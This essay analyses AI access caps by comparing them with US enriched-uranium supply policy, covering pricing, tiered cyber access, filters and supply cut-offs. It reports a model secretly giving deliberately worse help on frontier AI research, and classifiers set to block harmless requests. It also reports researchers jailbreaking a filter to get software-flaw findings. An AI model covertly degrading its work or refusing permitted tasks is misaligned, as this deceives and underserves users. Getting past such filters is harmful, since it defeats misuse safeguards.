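So two of the five governments that had declined a plant for civilian fuel were prepared, at least in their defence ministries, to support one with a military purpose. American officials continued to worry about West Germany. The Atomic Energy Commission's *German Participation in Pierrelatte Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (1963) considered why the country might want an independent supply of enriched uranium, and what the United States could do if the West Germans decided to help pay for the plant that France was by then building alone.

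Cheap fuel probably stopped the joint civilian plant, or at least removed the main argument for it. It did much less to weaken the military motive, and in the German and Italian case a French decision ended the project.

### France builds at Pierrelatte

France had begun to consider a national plant in late 1956, when it saw that Euratom was unlikely to pay for one. *D&D of the French High Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (Behar, Guiberteau and colleagues, 2003), written by employees of the plant's owner and its operator, reports that France chose the site, at Pierrelatte in the south of the country, in 1958 and built the plant between 1960 and 1964. Its four units, for low, medium, high and very high enrichment, had 2,096 diffusion stages in all and came into service between 1964 and 1967.

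The plant's purpose was military. The Press' *Enriched Uranium* (1967) reported a French announcement that the plant had been producing uranium enriched to more than 90 per cent since 29 March that year. France used the material in the trigger of its first hydrogen bomb, which it exploded in 1968. Philippe and Glaser estimate that the plant produced about 35 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for military purposes before it stopped in 1996. That was all the highly enriched uranium France ever made, though estimates of this kind can be wrong by 20 to 40 per cent.

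However cheap the American fuel was, it did not address France's military reasons for building its own enrichment plant, because it was capped at 20 per cent enrichment and came with inspectors. The United States did try to address those reasons by hinting several times from 1958 that France might eventually get uranium-235 for its weapons. But it strongly opposed the Pierrelatte plant, and France built it anyway. The hints were much weaker than a contract, and France had already seen Washington block the British deal.

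Britain responded differently to a firmer offer. It already had nuclear weapons and an enrichment plant at Capenhurst. In the late 1950s it sought a contract for 10 to 12 years' supply of American uranium-235, paying in plutonium. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records Eisenhower's approval and notes that the deal would spare Britain from building another diffusion plant. Capenhurst stopped producing highly enriched uranium in 1962, according to Philippe and Glaser. Outside supply can apparently replace even military production if the supplier lifts the cap and the customer trusts the supplier, but a supplier will lift the cap only for its closest allies.

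The American offer may still have delayed France. The French had wanted to start building the joint plant in July 1957 but did not start their own until 1960. Some of that delay came from the failed agreement with West Germany and Italy, and some from the secrecy around the technology. SIPRI judges that American policy as a whole, including its secrecy, delayed the spread of enrichment plants but did not stop it.

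### The rival's cost falls

The American price was low compared with the cost of a European diffusion plant. By 1960 researchers in West Germany and the Netherlands were working on gas centrifuges, which need far less electricity than diffusion plants. *Control of and Cooperation in Gas Centrifuge Research and Development Technology* (Wells, 1960), a memorandum from the Atomic Energy Commission to the State Department, compared the likely cost of centrifuge uranium with the published American price. A plant based on a design the Germans had already published would produce uranium at about ten times that price. A newer model, already on sale, would reduce the cost to two to four times the American price. General Electric thought that with $6 million of research, a plant could be running within five years and producing uranium at roughly the American price.

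Such a plant would cost $17 million to $24 million, a fraction of the estimate for the joint diffusion plant, and need only about one megawatt of electricity. Wells thought that 20 to 30 countries might have the engineering skills to build one. A price that was less than half of a rival's cost in 1957 might therefore give no advantage by 1965. The United States classified its own centrifuge research in 1960 and asked the other countries to do the same, rather than cutting the price again. They kept their work secret but continued it, and centrifuge plants opened in Europe in the early 1970s.

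The forecast was for a technology that nobody had yet proved on a large scale, and the commission had an interest in taking the danger seriously. But the forecast shows how a supplier can lose its advantage without doing anything wrong, because the customer may be able to use a cheaper method instead of copying the supplier's.

### Renting telephone lines to newcomers

Telephone regulators have tested the effect of cheap access many times, but with the opposite aim. In the United States, the Telecommunications Act of 1996 required established local telephone companies to rent parts of their networks to newcomers. The European Union imposed a similar duty from 2001 for the copper line between each customer and the local exchange. Regulators controlled the rent. They wanted immediate competition, but many also hoped the newcomers would eventually build their own networks.

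The economist Martin Cave called this progression the ladder of investment. A newcomer might begin by reselling the established company's broadband service. Once it had enough customers, it could rent the bare copper lines and install its own equipment in the exchanges, and later it could lay its own lines. At each stage it would gain customers and experience that made the next investment less risky. Cave recommended that regulators raise the price of the lower rungs over time, or withdraw them, because a newcomer with cheap access might otherwise not make the next investment.

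Marc Bourreau and Pınar Doğan examined that danger in *Unbundling the local loop* (2005). In their model, a newcomer can rent lines from an established company until it builds its own network, and building gets cheaper over time. The more the newcomer profits from renting, the longer it waits to build, which is known as the replacement effect. If unregulated, the established company therefore sets a low rent to delay competition from a rival with its own network, and the newcomer builds later than would be best for society.

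An invented example shows how long the delay can be. Suppose a network costs 100 to build today, the cost falls by 5 per cent a year, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. A newcomer then saves 15 per cent of the cost by waiting a year. It would earn 20 a year with its own network. If rent is high and it earns only 2 a year from rented lines, building adds 18 a year, which is more than the 15 it would save by waiting, so it builds now. If rent is low and it earns 8, building adds only 12. It then waits until the network costs less than 80, when another year's wait would save less than 12. That takes between four and five years.

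The evidence mostly points the same way. *Do Unbundling Policies Discourage CLEC Facilities-Based Investment?* (Crandall, Ingraham and Singer, 2004) compared American states and found that where rents were high relative to the cost of building, the lines newcomers built grew faster relative to the lines they rented. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because low rents increase the number of rented lines, which lowers the ratio even if newcomers build just as much.

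Grajek and Röller (2012) measured investment directly in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, using ten years of data on more than 70 telephone companies in 20 European countries. They tried to account for regulators responding to investment as well as influencing it. They found that stronger access regulation reduced investment in the industry as a whole and by individual companies, including the established ones. Established companies have less reason to improve a network if they must share it cheaply.

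Bacache, Bourreau and Gaudin (2014) tested the ladder in *Dynamic Entry and Investment in New Infrastructures*, using data from 15 European countries between 2002 and 2010. They found no evidence that newcomers moved from renting lines to building new access networks. But they found that newcomers moved from reselling a complete service to renting bare lines and installing their own equipment. Access seems to have encouraged this cheaper investment but not the more expensive step of building a network.

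A ladder that nobody climbs to the top would suit a supplier that wants to discourage frontier projects, because its customers might stop at adapting its model or running smaller models of their own. The comparison applies best to companies, since a government might want a frontier model as a weapon, and no newcomer laid its own telephone cables for that reason.

### The highest price that still deters

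Suppose that a builder wants AI mainly in order to use it. Let c be the cost of a unit of AI work on its own system, including development, failed attempts and upkeep. Let i be the extra amount per unit that it would pay for independence and for the uses that the supplier withholds, and let r be its allowance for the risk of losing access. It buys access at price p if

p < c − i − r.

A supplier that only has to match the builder's cost would charge up to c. To deter the builder, it has to set its price below c by the full value of i and r. In the uranium case, European production would have cost $16 to $32 more per gram than American fuel at the $16 price. The five partners behaved as if independence and security of supply were worth less than this difference, while France behaved as if they were worth more.

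The limit may also fall faster than the builder's cost. If c is 30, i is 8 and r is 6, the supplier can charge just under 16. If the builder's cost then falls by a quarter each year while i and r stay the same, the limit drops to 8.5 after one year and to about 2.9 after two. After three years it is below zero, and the supplier would have to pay the builder to remain a customer. The limit would fall more slowly if the builder's use grew enough to spread the value of independence over many more units. Even so, a price fixed for ten years is unlikely to deter anyone for that long unless it starts very low.

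This matters most for builders that would be content with an older level of capability, because the cost of reaching any given level tends to fall as methods improve. A supplier that offers last year's model therefore has to compete with the falling cost of copying it. The cost of reaching the frontier does not necessarily fall, because the frontier moves, so a supplier that keeps improving its model at the same price makes builders aim at a more expensive target.

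Charging every customer the same low price is expensive. By July 1957 Eisenhower had raised the allocation to 100 tonnes of uranium-235, half of it for other countries, according to a statement kept by the American Presidency Project. He valued it all at $1.7 billion, or $17 a gram. At the old price of $25, the foreign half would have brought in about $400 million more, nearly three times the estimated cost of the joint European plant. The actual loss was smaller, because foreigners would have bought less at the old price and deliveries would take years. But most of the buyers who got the discount would never have built an enrichment plant.

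The United States could afford this because its plants had spare capacity that the military had already paid for. An AI supplier has also paid for its models by the time it sells access to them, but the chips that run them are rarely idle. The supplier could instead sell that chip time to customers who would pay more, or use it to develop its next model. When chips are scarce, keeping the price low for everyone could cost the supplier far more than the electricity and hardware that the customers use.

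Offering a low price only to likely builders would cost less than offering it to everyone, but it would reward countries for threatening to build. The American policy of charging foreign and domestic customers the same price avoided that. It also gave foreign buyers some protection, since the government could not raise their price without raising it for its own industry. An AI supplier could likewise tie its foreign price to its domestic price. That would address countries' fear of being overcharged once they have given up their own projects, though it would not help if the price rose for everyone.

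## Setting the cap: which uses are left out and who still has reason to build

The United States offered cheap uranium but barred its use in bombs, so France still built its own plant. A supplier of capped AI has the same problem. The more uses it withholds, the less damage its customers can do, but the more others can gain by building a system without those limits.

This trade-off is harder for some uses than for others. Few governments would pay for a frontier project to design a pathogen, so a supplier can refuse to help with pathogens without giving many of them a reason to build. But many armed forces want to break into foreign networks, and refusing to help with that leaves them a reason to build.

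Filters make the trade-off worse because they cannot perfectly separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange and block anything that looks dangerous. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless too, so someone who gets slightly past the filter (a minor "jailbreak") usually reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made this "safety margin" much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

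In June 2026 researchers at Amazon got past the filter and had Fable 5 identify flaws in software. Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Better filters can avoid some of these false alarms. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the September 2026 filters intervened about 60 per cent less often per session on cybersecurity, partly because the company now allowed users to look for software flaws. The biology filters fired 85 per cent less often on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. By improving its filters, a supplier can make the offer more attractive without giving up much safety, which it cannot do simply by allowing more uses.

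### Products made worse on purpose

Manufacturers sometimes put extra work into making a product worse so that they can charge different customers different prices. In *Pricing Damaged Goods*, McAfee (2007) describes a Sharp DVD player with one control hidden, which let the company mass-produce essentially one machine and sell it as two products. In *Damaged Goods*, Deneckere and McAfee (1996) found that this practice can leave the seller and all its customers at least as well off as before.

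Suppose a product is worth 100 to a specialist and 40 to an ordinary user. If the seller offers only one version, it does best by charging 100 and selling only to the specialist, since selling to both at 40 would bring in only 80. Now suppose it also offers a damaged version, without a feature that mainly specialists need. This version is worth 45 to the specialist and 35 to the ordinary user. The seller can charge 34 for it and 88 for the full version. The specialist still prefers the full version, which gives a gain of 12 compared with 11 for the damaged one. The seller earns 122, and both customers are better off.

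Selling a damaged version works because the damage lowers its value much more for the specialist than for the ordinary user. McAfee showed that it is unprofitable if every customer gets the same share of the full version's value from the damaged one. If the damaged version in the example were worth half as much as the full one to each customer, the seller could charge 20 for it but would have to cut the full version's price to 70 to keep the specialist from switching. The seller would then earn 90 in total, less than it earned by selling only to the specialist.

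Capped AI resembles the profitable case. The cap that separates Claude Fable from Claude Mythos removes things most customers rarely want, and it lets the supplier reach customers it would otherwise have to turn away. For example, Anthropic blocked biology broadly at first so that it could release Fable 5 to users in other fields.

But the theory assumes that anyone who wants the full version can get it by paying, and the companies that cap AI do not sell it that way. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens, the same as Fable 5.2. Customers get Mythos by passing a check. OpenAI also warns that a purchase or contract does not guarantee access to its least restricted cybersecurity models.

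An ordinary seller wants the specialist to find the cheap version inadequate, because the specialist will then buy the expensive one. If the supplier refuses to sell the expensive one, the specialist may build its own instead. Suppose it could do so for 50, for a net gain of 50. That is more than the 45 it would gain from the damaged version even if that were free. The most profitable kind of damage, which affects specialists but not ordinary users, therefore also leaves specialists with the most reason to build.

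### The caps in use in late 2026

The public version of Anthropic's best model is Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the filters normally pass suspect cybersecurity requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and suspect biology requests to Claude Opus 5. Under rules introduced with Fable 5.1, users can use Fable to search for software flaws but not to write exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. They can ask it about medicine, but questions about life sciences research and development go to an Opus model.

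Most customers would hardly notice the cap. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards activated in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The cap does affect some test scores. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent on a set of programming tasks, against 60.9 per cent for Mythos 5.1. On a set of scientific research tasks, the scores of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differed by less than one point.

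Customers who need more access can apply for it. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (April 2026) set out the principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's guide to its Daybreak programme describe the tiers into which each company now sorts cybersecurity customers.

| Tier | Who can get it | What it adds | Main terms |
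|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Identity check; decision in about two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Writing exploits and attacking systems with the owner's permission | Evidence of security work, background checks, at most 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Joint review with the US government, at most 25 users |
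| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work | The newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their usual safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals on the newest models, plus special cybersecurity models | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

Applicants have to prove who they are. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for their business registration. OpenAI runs similar checks, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September 2026 individual members have also needed a physical security key. Even in its highest tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Neither company lets customers resell this access. Anthropic will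 approve some security services and products that customers build on it, but not yet any product whose users can prompt the model themselves.

An intermediate kind of cap gives customers the model's results without direct access to the model. A company can use Claude Security to have Mythos scan its code, list flaws and suggest repairs, but it cannot ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because it lets a malicious user try to steer the model. This looks like a good design for an offer to everyone. Its main weakness is that customers must show their code to the supplier's system, which a defence ministry may refuse to do.

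Suppliers also limit quantity. If an organisation exceeds the user limit for one of Anthropic's two higher tiers, all its users lose access to that tier until the organisation is back within the limit. In October 2026, subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan could use up to half their weekly allowance on Fable and Mythos together and had to pay extra beyond that. The weekly limits probably reflect scarce computing power more than danger, but they would still constrain a national health service that wanted to run on Fable.

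The bluntest cap is to exclude a whole country. Anthropic already refused to serve China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to any firm more than 50 per cent owned by companies based in an excluded country, wherever the firm operates. One of its reasons was that such firms could use its models to improve their own. Some Chinese users still get access. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports that Anthropic looks for them by checking the time zones of users' computers and by targeting services that relay requests through accounts abroad. Exclusion does not remove a country's reason to build its own models. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) credits the absence of American products with spurring the growth of Chinese models, though it does not separate this from China's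 many other reasons for building them.

The published criteria for refusing an applicant would also shut out many builders. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risk that a government could compel access, the risk that someone could divert the capabilities, and work mainly for military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible precautions, but a state that might start a frontier project often has a strong military and the legal power to take over what its companies have. So the customers who would need the looser tiers to give up building are among the least likely to get them.

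### How far access meets each motive

A potential builder may stay out even if capped access leaves out one of the uses it wants, because a project usually needs several uses to justify its cost. Suppose a state values the commercial uses of a frontier system at 60 and the military uses at 50, and a project is certain to succeed but costs 80. With no access, the state builds. If capped access supplies all the commercial uses, building adds only the military uses, which are worth less than the project costs. The danger is that the state then builds a smaller system for the military uses alone, which would be worthwhile if it cost 30, although it may not count as a frontier project.

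Commercial users are the easiest to satisfy. A bank, a retailer or a tax office loses little by accepting today's caps, but a drug company loses more. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins that bound to their targets nearly half the time, where 10 to 15 per cent is typical, and the public version diverts this kind of work to a weaker model. Anthropic enrolled the first users of its life sciences programme in partnership with the US government. If foreign drug companies have to wait longer for such tools than their American competitors, their governments will have a commercial reason to want a model of their own. Security companies have a similar worry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. Treating foreign and domestic firms equally would address much of this concern at little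 risk, provided the supplier can vet both equally well.

Language should be easy to provide too, since a supplier has no safety reason to withhold good Swahili or Estonian, or a country's own account of its history. But a supplier may refuse to help a government control political speech. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, forbids customers to use its models to find content for a government to censor. A government that wants AI for that purpose has to look for another supplier or build a model itself. This part of the cap exists to protect citizens from their own government, and preventing a competing project would not justify loosening it.

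Armed forces and intelligence agencies get much less. The same policy rules out designing weapons, choosing targets, managing a battlefield and tracking people without their consent. Anthropic may agree to different terms with some governments if it thinks the remaining restrictions are adequate, so a close ally could get more. But an intelligence agency must also worry about who can see its questions. Anthropic normally has to keep data from Fable and Mythos for 30 days to look for misuse. It is introducing a system that stores this data on the customer's own cloud instead, which would help, though the agency would still depend on a foreign company's model.

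Even a supplier's own government may not be content with such terms. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, takes an early 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense as a sign that governments will want AI to be either under their own control or open to all. For military purposes, capped access is a weak substitute for ownership, and raising the cap would help only governments the supplier is willing to arm.

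In cybersecurity, the tiers and scanning products offer a government most of what it needs to find and repair flaws in its own systems, but almost nothing for breaking into someone else's. Defensive access still helps the supplier, since some governments want offensive tools mainly because they feel exposed, and better defences would make them less so. It would not satisfy governments that want those tools for espionage or war.

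The early history of Mythos gives some idea of how governments react when a supplier withholds a capability. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to about 50 organisations, most of them American companies. According to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*, banks, regulators and governments elsewhere were alarmed and lobbied to be let in. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. The first response was to ask for access, which is encouraging for anyone designing an offer. But it is weak evidence about whether governments will build their own systems, because a government can start lobbying in a week while a frontier project takes years, and some may have done both.

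A supplier that wants fewer frontier projects has a second reason to withhold automated AI research, which does not apply to the other uses, because such help would make a builder's own project cheaper. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it limited the model's help with frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or organising training across many machines. At first it did this secretly, with the system giving worse help instead of refusing, for instance by altering the user's request or adjusting the model's internal activity. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic and agreed to make the limits visible after researchers objected. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether.

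This cap affects very few people, but those people know how to build AI. The Interconnects essay reports that the cap strengthened the resolve of people working on open models, who wanted AI that they could trust and modify. That is one researcher's account of his colleagues, and most of them were already building models. Still, a secret limit is a bad idea for any supplier that wants states to rely on it, because a customer that has received deliberately poor work without warning may doubt everything else it receives. The line is also hard to draw, because Anthropic recommends Fable 5.2 for running experiments that improve machine-learning systems, and much frontier research consists of such experiments. A builder that wants to use AI to make better AI will get some help from capped access, but it will need its own system to get the rest.

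Prestige comes from ownership, so a customer gets none. A share in a joint project might provide some, but that goes beyond access. Access also cannot free a builder from coercion, because the supplier's government can change the cap overnight, as foreign customers learned in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to withhold both from foreign nationals. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations after the government approved this on 26 June, and restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports that Washington asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

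Dennis and colleagues observe that the power to pressure recipients looks bad to anyone who cares about their self-determination but may appeal to a supplying state pursuing its own geopolitical aims. A supplier that mainly wants to deter projects should want less of this power, since each use of it reminds builders why they might want their own system.

### The supplier keeps the unrestricted system

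Even under a generous offer, the supplier accepts no cap on its own use. It can use its system for espionage, weapons and research, while its customers are limited to uses such as preparing tax returns. It also has the newest system first. Anthropic gave its early partners access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software before similar models became widely available. To a country with no partners on the list, those two months of early access were a head start for American organisations. A government might reasonably take cheaper access as a reason to worry more about what the supplier is keeping for itself.

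One reply is that the supplier still has its system when another state starts building its own. That state remains exposed for the years its project takes, and the supplier will keep improving its system in the meantime. This reply is persuasive for a middle power that could never catch up, but much less so for China, which could hope to match an American supplier and deter it from using its system aggressively.

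The supplier could also give recipients early access to its best defensive tools. This would reduce the fear of cyber-attack but do little against better weapons or faster military research. It also depends on trust, because a state that lets a foreign system scan its networks may be showing a potential attacker their weak points. Running the scanner on the recipient's own machines would avoid this but put the model's weights at risk.

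A more direct answer is for the supplier to accept limits on its own conduct. The Forethought plan includes a promise not to violate other countries' sovereignty, and under MIRI's plan the leading powers stop frontier development themselves. A promise about conduct is hard to check, since an AI system that plans cyber-attacks runs in the same data centres as one that answers customers' questions. The US government currently helps decide which customers get Anthropic's highest tier. Before recipients could trust such a promise much, they would need some say over the supplier in return, perhaps through inspectors who could see what its largest systems were doing.

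How much the objection matters depends on what the recipient already fears. Belgium and the Netherlands have lived for decades beside allies with nuclear weapons, and an American AI system adds only a little to a dependence they have long accepted. For a rival great power, the supplier's unrestricted system may be the main reason to build its own, and loosening the cap on the rival's access doesn't change what the supplier can do.

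### When open-weight models catch up

Any cap loses its purpose once people can download a model that does what the supplier withholds. In the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5, for example, the US government shut off the model worldwide because Amazon's researchers had bypassed its safeguards and made it find software flaws. The flaws were routine rather than the hardest ones. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in showing that the bypass was harmless, tested other models on them. Every model it tested could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack, and several weaker models also found the flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights.

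The natural reply is to move the cap. It needs to cover only what the supplier's system can do and freely available models cannot, and that range shifts upwards as both improve. Anthropic has proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks whose first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models. A supplier could apply the same criterion to its cap and review each withheld use every few months. It has reason not to lift a restriction as soon as an open model can do the same task, because its own system may be more reliable or easier to use at scale, and attackers may lack the chips to run the open model.

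Open-weight models that catch up with closed ones can also reduce the reason to build. Suppose that they reach any given ability nine months after the best closed model, and that a frontier project takes three years. A builder that wants one particular ability, such as finding flaws in its own power grid's software, has little reason to start, because it will be able to download that ability long before its project is finished. A builder that wants to keep level with the supplier still has reason to build, because the supplier will have moved ahead by the time an ability can be downloaded. So although open models weaken the cap as a safety measure, they may discourage some of the projects that the cap would otherwise have provoked.

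Open models also limit how weak the capped system can be. If it is worse than a free model at something the customer needs, the customer will use the free model for that, and the supplier can no longer watch for misuse. Anthropic passes blocked requests to a weaker model, which helps because the customer usually gets some answer. But the filters on Fable 5.2 still pass cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, the same model as in June, while open models have kept improving. To keep these customers, a supplier has to update the weaker model often enough that it stays better than the models they can download.

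## Making the promise of supply believable: what the nuclear fuel cut-offs did

A builder that has given up its own project becomes more dependent on the supplier as its hospitals and ministries reorganise around the supplier's system. The supplier can then raise the price, add conditions or stop serving it. Both sides might gain if the supplier could promise in advance never to do this, but once the builder depends on it, the supplier will have reasons to break the promise. Economists call this a commitment problem.

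The earlier worked example shows roughly how believable the promise has to be. Access was worth 30 to the builder if it lasted, and a cut-off left the builder 20 worse off than if it had never relied on access. If the builder puts the chance of a cut-off at x, the expected value of access is 30 − 50x. Unconditional access had to be worth more than 20 to stop the builder, so it works only if x is below 20 per cent. Conditional access had to be worth more than 10, so it works if x is below 40 per cent.

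In the 1970s the United States raised the price of its enriched uranium, changed the conditions of sale and stopped taking orders. *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery* (Montange, 1986) reports that in 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission charged $26 for a separative work unit, the standard measure of enrichment, and guaranteed a ceiling of $30, adjusted for the cost of electricity and labour. It dropped the ceiling from the contracts it introduced in 1973. By July 1979 the price was $88.65, more than three times the 1967 figure, while American consumer prices had roughly doubled. The law required the government to recover its costs, so the increase probably had more to do with rising electricity costs and expensive work on the plants than with a wish to exploit customers, but they had to pay it regardless of the reason.

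### How the order books closed in 1974

Until 1973 a utility could sign a fuel contract about a year before its first delivery. The commission then began to require utilities to sign eight years ahead, for at least ten years' supply. Utilities that wanted their first fuel between July 1978 and June 1982 had to sign by 30 June 1974. A reactor costs far more than its fuel and is useless without it, so utilities asked for enough to supply every reactor they might build.

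By the deadline, the commission had contracts to fuel 273,000 megawatts of reactors and requests for another 91,000, according to a 1975 report by the congressional auditor GAO. The total of 364,000 exceeded what its three plants could supply, which was about 290,000 megawatts, or 320,000 with some changes to how they ran. The commission had already stopped signing long-term contracts on 9 June. During the freeze it made exceptions for Egypt, Israel and Iran because President Nixon had promised them fuel.

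The commission had always told foreign governments that it served customers in the order they applied. Under that rule Japan would have received firm contracts for 25 of its 27 requests and Western Europe for one of its 33. Officials thought this unfair and moved five of Japan's contracts to France, West Germany and Spain. On 6 August the commission announced that all 15 pending American requests and 33 of the 78 foreign ones would get firm contracts. It offered the other 45 foreign customers conditional contracts, which would take effect only if regulators allowed reactors to reuse plutonium as fuel. It would take no more long-term orders.

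Nixon promised the same day that the United States would supply the 45 customers whatever the regulators decided. He resigned three days later. According to *Nuclear Fuel Assurance* (Neff and Jacoby, 1979), customers signed only 27 of the conditional contracts, and 25 of those later ended, some because the customer had taken over someone else's firm contract. The other two, both South Korean, became firm.

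The shortage existed mainly on paper. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed exports, and its *Proposed Briefing by DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters* (1979) records a meeting that year. A member of the commission asked whether it had been clear in 1974 that reactors could not have used the fuel as fast as utilities had contracted for it. William Voigt, who ran the government's enrichment business, agreed that it had. Asked why officials had not handled it differently, he said they had been trying to pass enrichment to private companies. GAO later found the government's plants running at about 40 per cent of capacity.

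The United States became an unreliable supplier largely by accident. It set a rule that encouraged customers to order too much, assumed the orders reflected real demand, and was reluctant to build another plant because it hoped someone else would. An AI supplier could easily make similar mistakes. If it asked governments to reserve computing power years ahead, they would reserve more than they needed, and it might then turn away customers while its chips sat idle.

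American officials soon saw the damage. The NSSM 209 Study Group's *U.S. Policy on Enriched Uranium*, a secret report from late 1974, warned that the "contracting gap" was pushing customers towards other suppliers and programmes of their own. It judged that customers seemed to care more about reliability than price. It added that, for foreign policy, how foreigners saw Washington's plans mattered more than Washington's own confidence in them.

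### Did the closure create Europe's enrichment industry?

The main European enrichment projects began before the order books closed. This counts against the common claim, which Montange repeats, that the closure forced foreign governments to develop competing plants. If that were true, a single lapse by the supplier would have undone the effect of two decades of cheap fuel. But West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain had set up Urenco, which enriches uranium with centrifuges, in 1970, and Eurodif, a consortium using French diffusion technology, followed in 1972. European utilities also began buying enrichment from the Soviet Union in 1970.

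Neff and Jacoby explain that European companies had begun to sell reactors abroad, and depending on America for fuel put them at a disadvantage against American competitors. In 1971 the United States proposed building new enrichment plants jointly with other countries, but it insisted on keeping access to every market for its own enrichment services. To many Europeans this confirmed that American talk of security was a cover for commercial ambition.

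In March 1974, three months before the freeze, the Atomic Energy Commission's Brussels office reported that Europeans had little interest in its long-term contracts. GAO says the main reasons included the progress of Urenco and Eurodif and European utilities' wish to stay free to buy from them. Few utilities had yet committed to reactors that would need fuel in the period the contracts covered. The freeze cannot have caused this lack of interest, but the rigid contracts of 1973 may have contributed to it.

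At the end of May the Brussels office still expected requests for only seven reactors, but the Europeans changed their minds and had submitted 33 requests by 30 June. Urenco had fallen about two years behind schedule, and after the oil crisis France planned more reactors than its share of Eurodif could supply. Europeans evidently still wanted American fuel while their own plants were late or too small. Most of their requests ended in conditional contracts, which left Urenco, Eurodif and the Soviet Union with demand that the United States might have served for a decade or more.

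The closure therefore probably helped Europe's enrichment industry find customers, though it did not start that industry. Neff and Jacoby conclude that it sped up commitments to the European plants and to Soviet supply. It is impossible to say how much smaller those plants would otherwise have been, since the oil crisis was also pushing governments towards energy independence. For someone designing an AI offer, the danger of restricting access is greatest when a rival project already exists and is short of customers.

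### Brazil's deal with West Germany

In June 1975 Brazil agreed to buy up to eight reactors from West Germany, together with an industrial enrichment plant, a fuel factory and a pilot plant for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. A year earlier, the Americans had stopped signing contracts while Brazil and other countries had requests pending, which makes it look as if the halt caused the deal.

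The episode probably helped push Brazil toward West Germany. A country that cannot count on American fuel has less reason to buy an American reactor, and the episode gave Brazilians who wanted independence a good argument. But Brazil had already bought experimental centrifuges from West Germany in the 1950s, when American fuel was becoming cheap and plentiful, and it had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany was also offering enrichment and reprocessing plants, which American policy barred from export, so German companies could win orders by including them.

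The reprocessing plant is the best evidence that Brazil wanted more than secure fuel, because a reliable supply of enriched uranium would not have enabled it to separate plutonium. The closure may explain when Brazil signed and how easily its government defended the deal at home, but it does not explain why Brazil wanted the whole fuel cycle.

### The 1978 Act and the customers who left

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada responded by demanding new safeguards on uranium it had already agreed to sell. It stopped deliveries to the European Community, Japan and Switzerland in 1977 when they did not accept the safeguards in time, and relaxed the embargo about a year later. Neff and Jacoby report that the embargo held up contracts worth more than $300 million but did not affect electricity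 supply.

The United States changed its rules more slowly. When the NRC began examining sensitive exports more closely in March 1975, many foreigners mistook the resulting delays for a ban. West Germany's research minister said that it "underlines the need to become as independent as possible from foreign energy sources". In March 1978, Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which required countries without nuclear weapons, including those that already had agreements, to open all their nuclear facilities to international inspectors to keep receiving American fuel. The Act also sought an American veto over reprocessing.

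Congress hoped that the clear conditions in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 would make US nuclear exports more predictable. Many customers thought the Act made them less predictable, because a country that did not meet all the conditions now depended on exemptions from the president, which Congress could overturn. Neff and Jacoby point out that some of the countries left with the least assurance of supply were those where it might do the most to prevent proliferation.

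A German utility, Badenwerk, ended one of its American contracts in February 1979. Its representatives told American officials that they were pleased with the price, the quality and the deliveries. But they worried about the export licence, because several government departments and agencies had to approve it and any one of them could hold up the fuel. They were also willing to pay more elsewhere, according to the Energy Department's account of the meeting, which Shea (1979) passed on to the NRC in *Staff Meetings with Euratom and DOE Representatives*.

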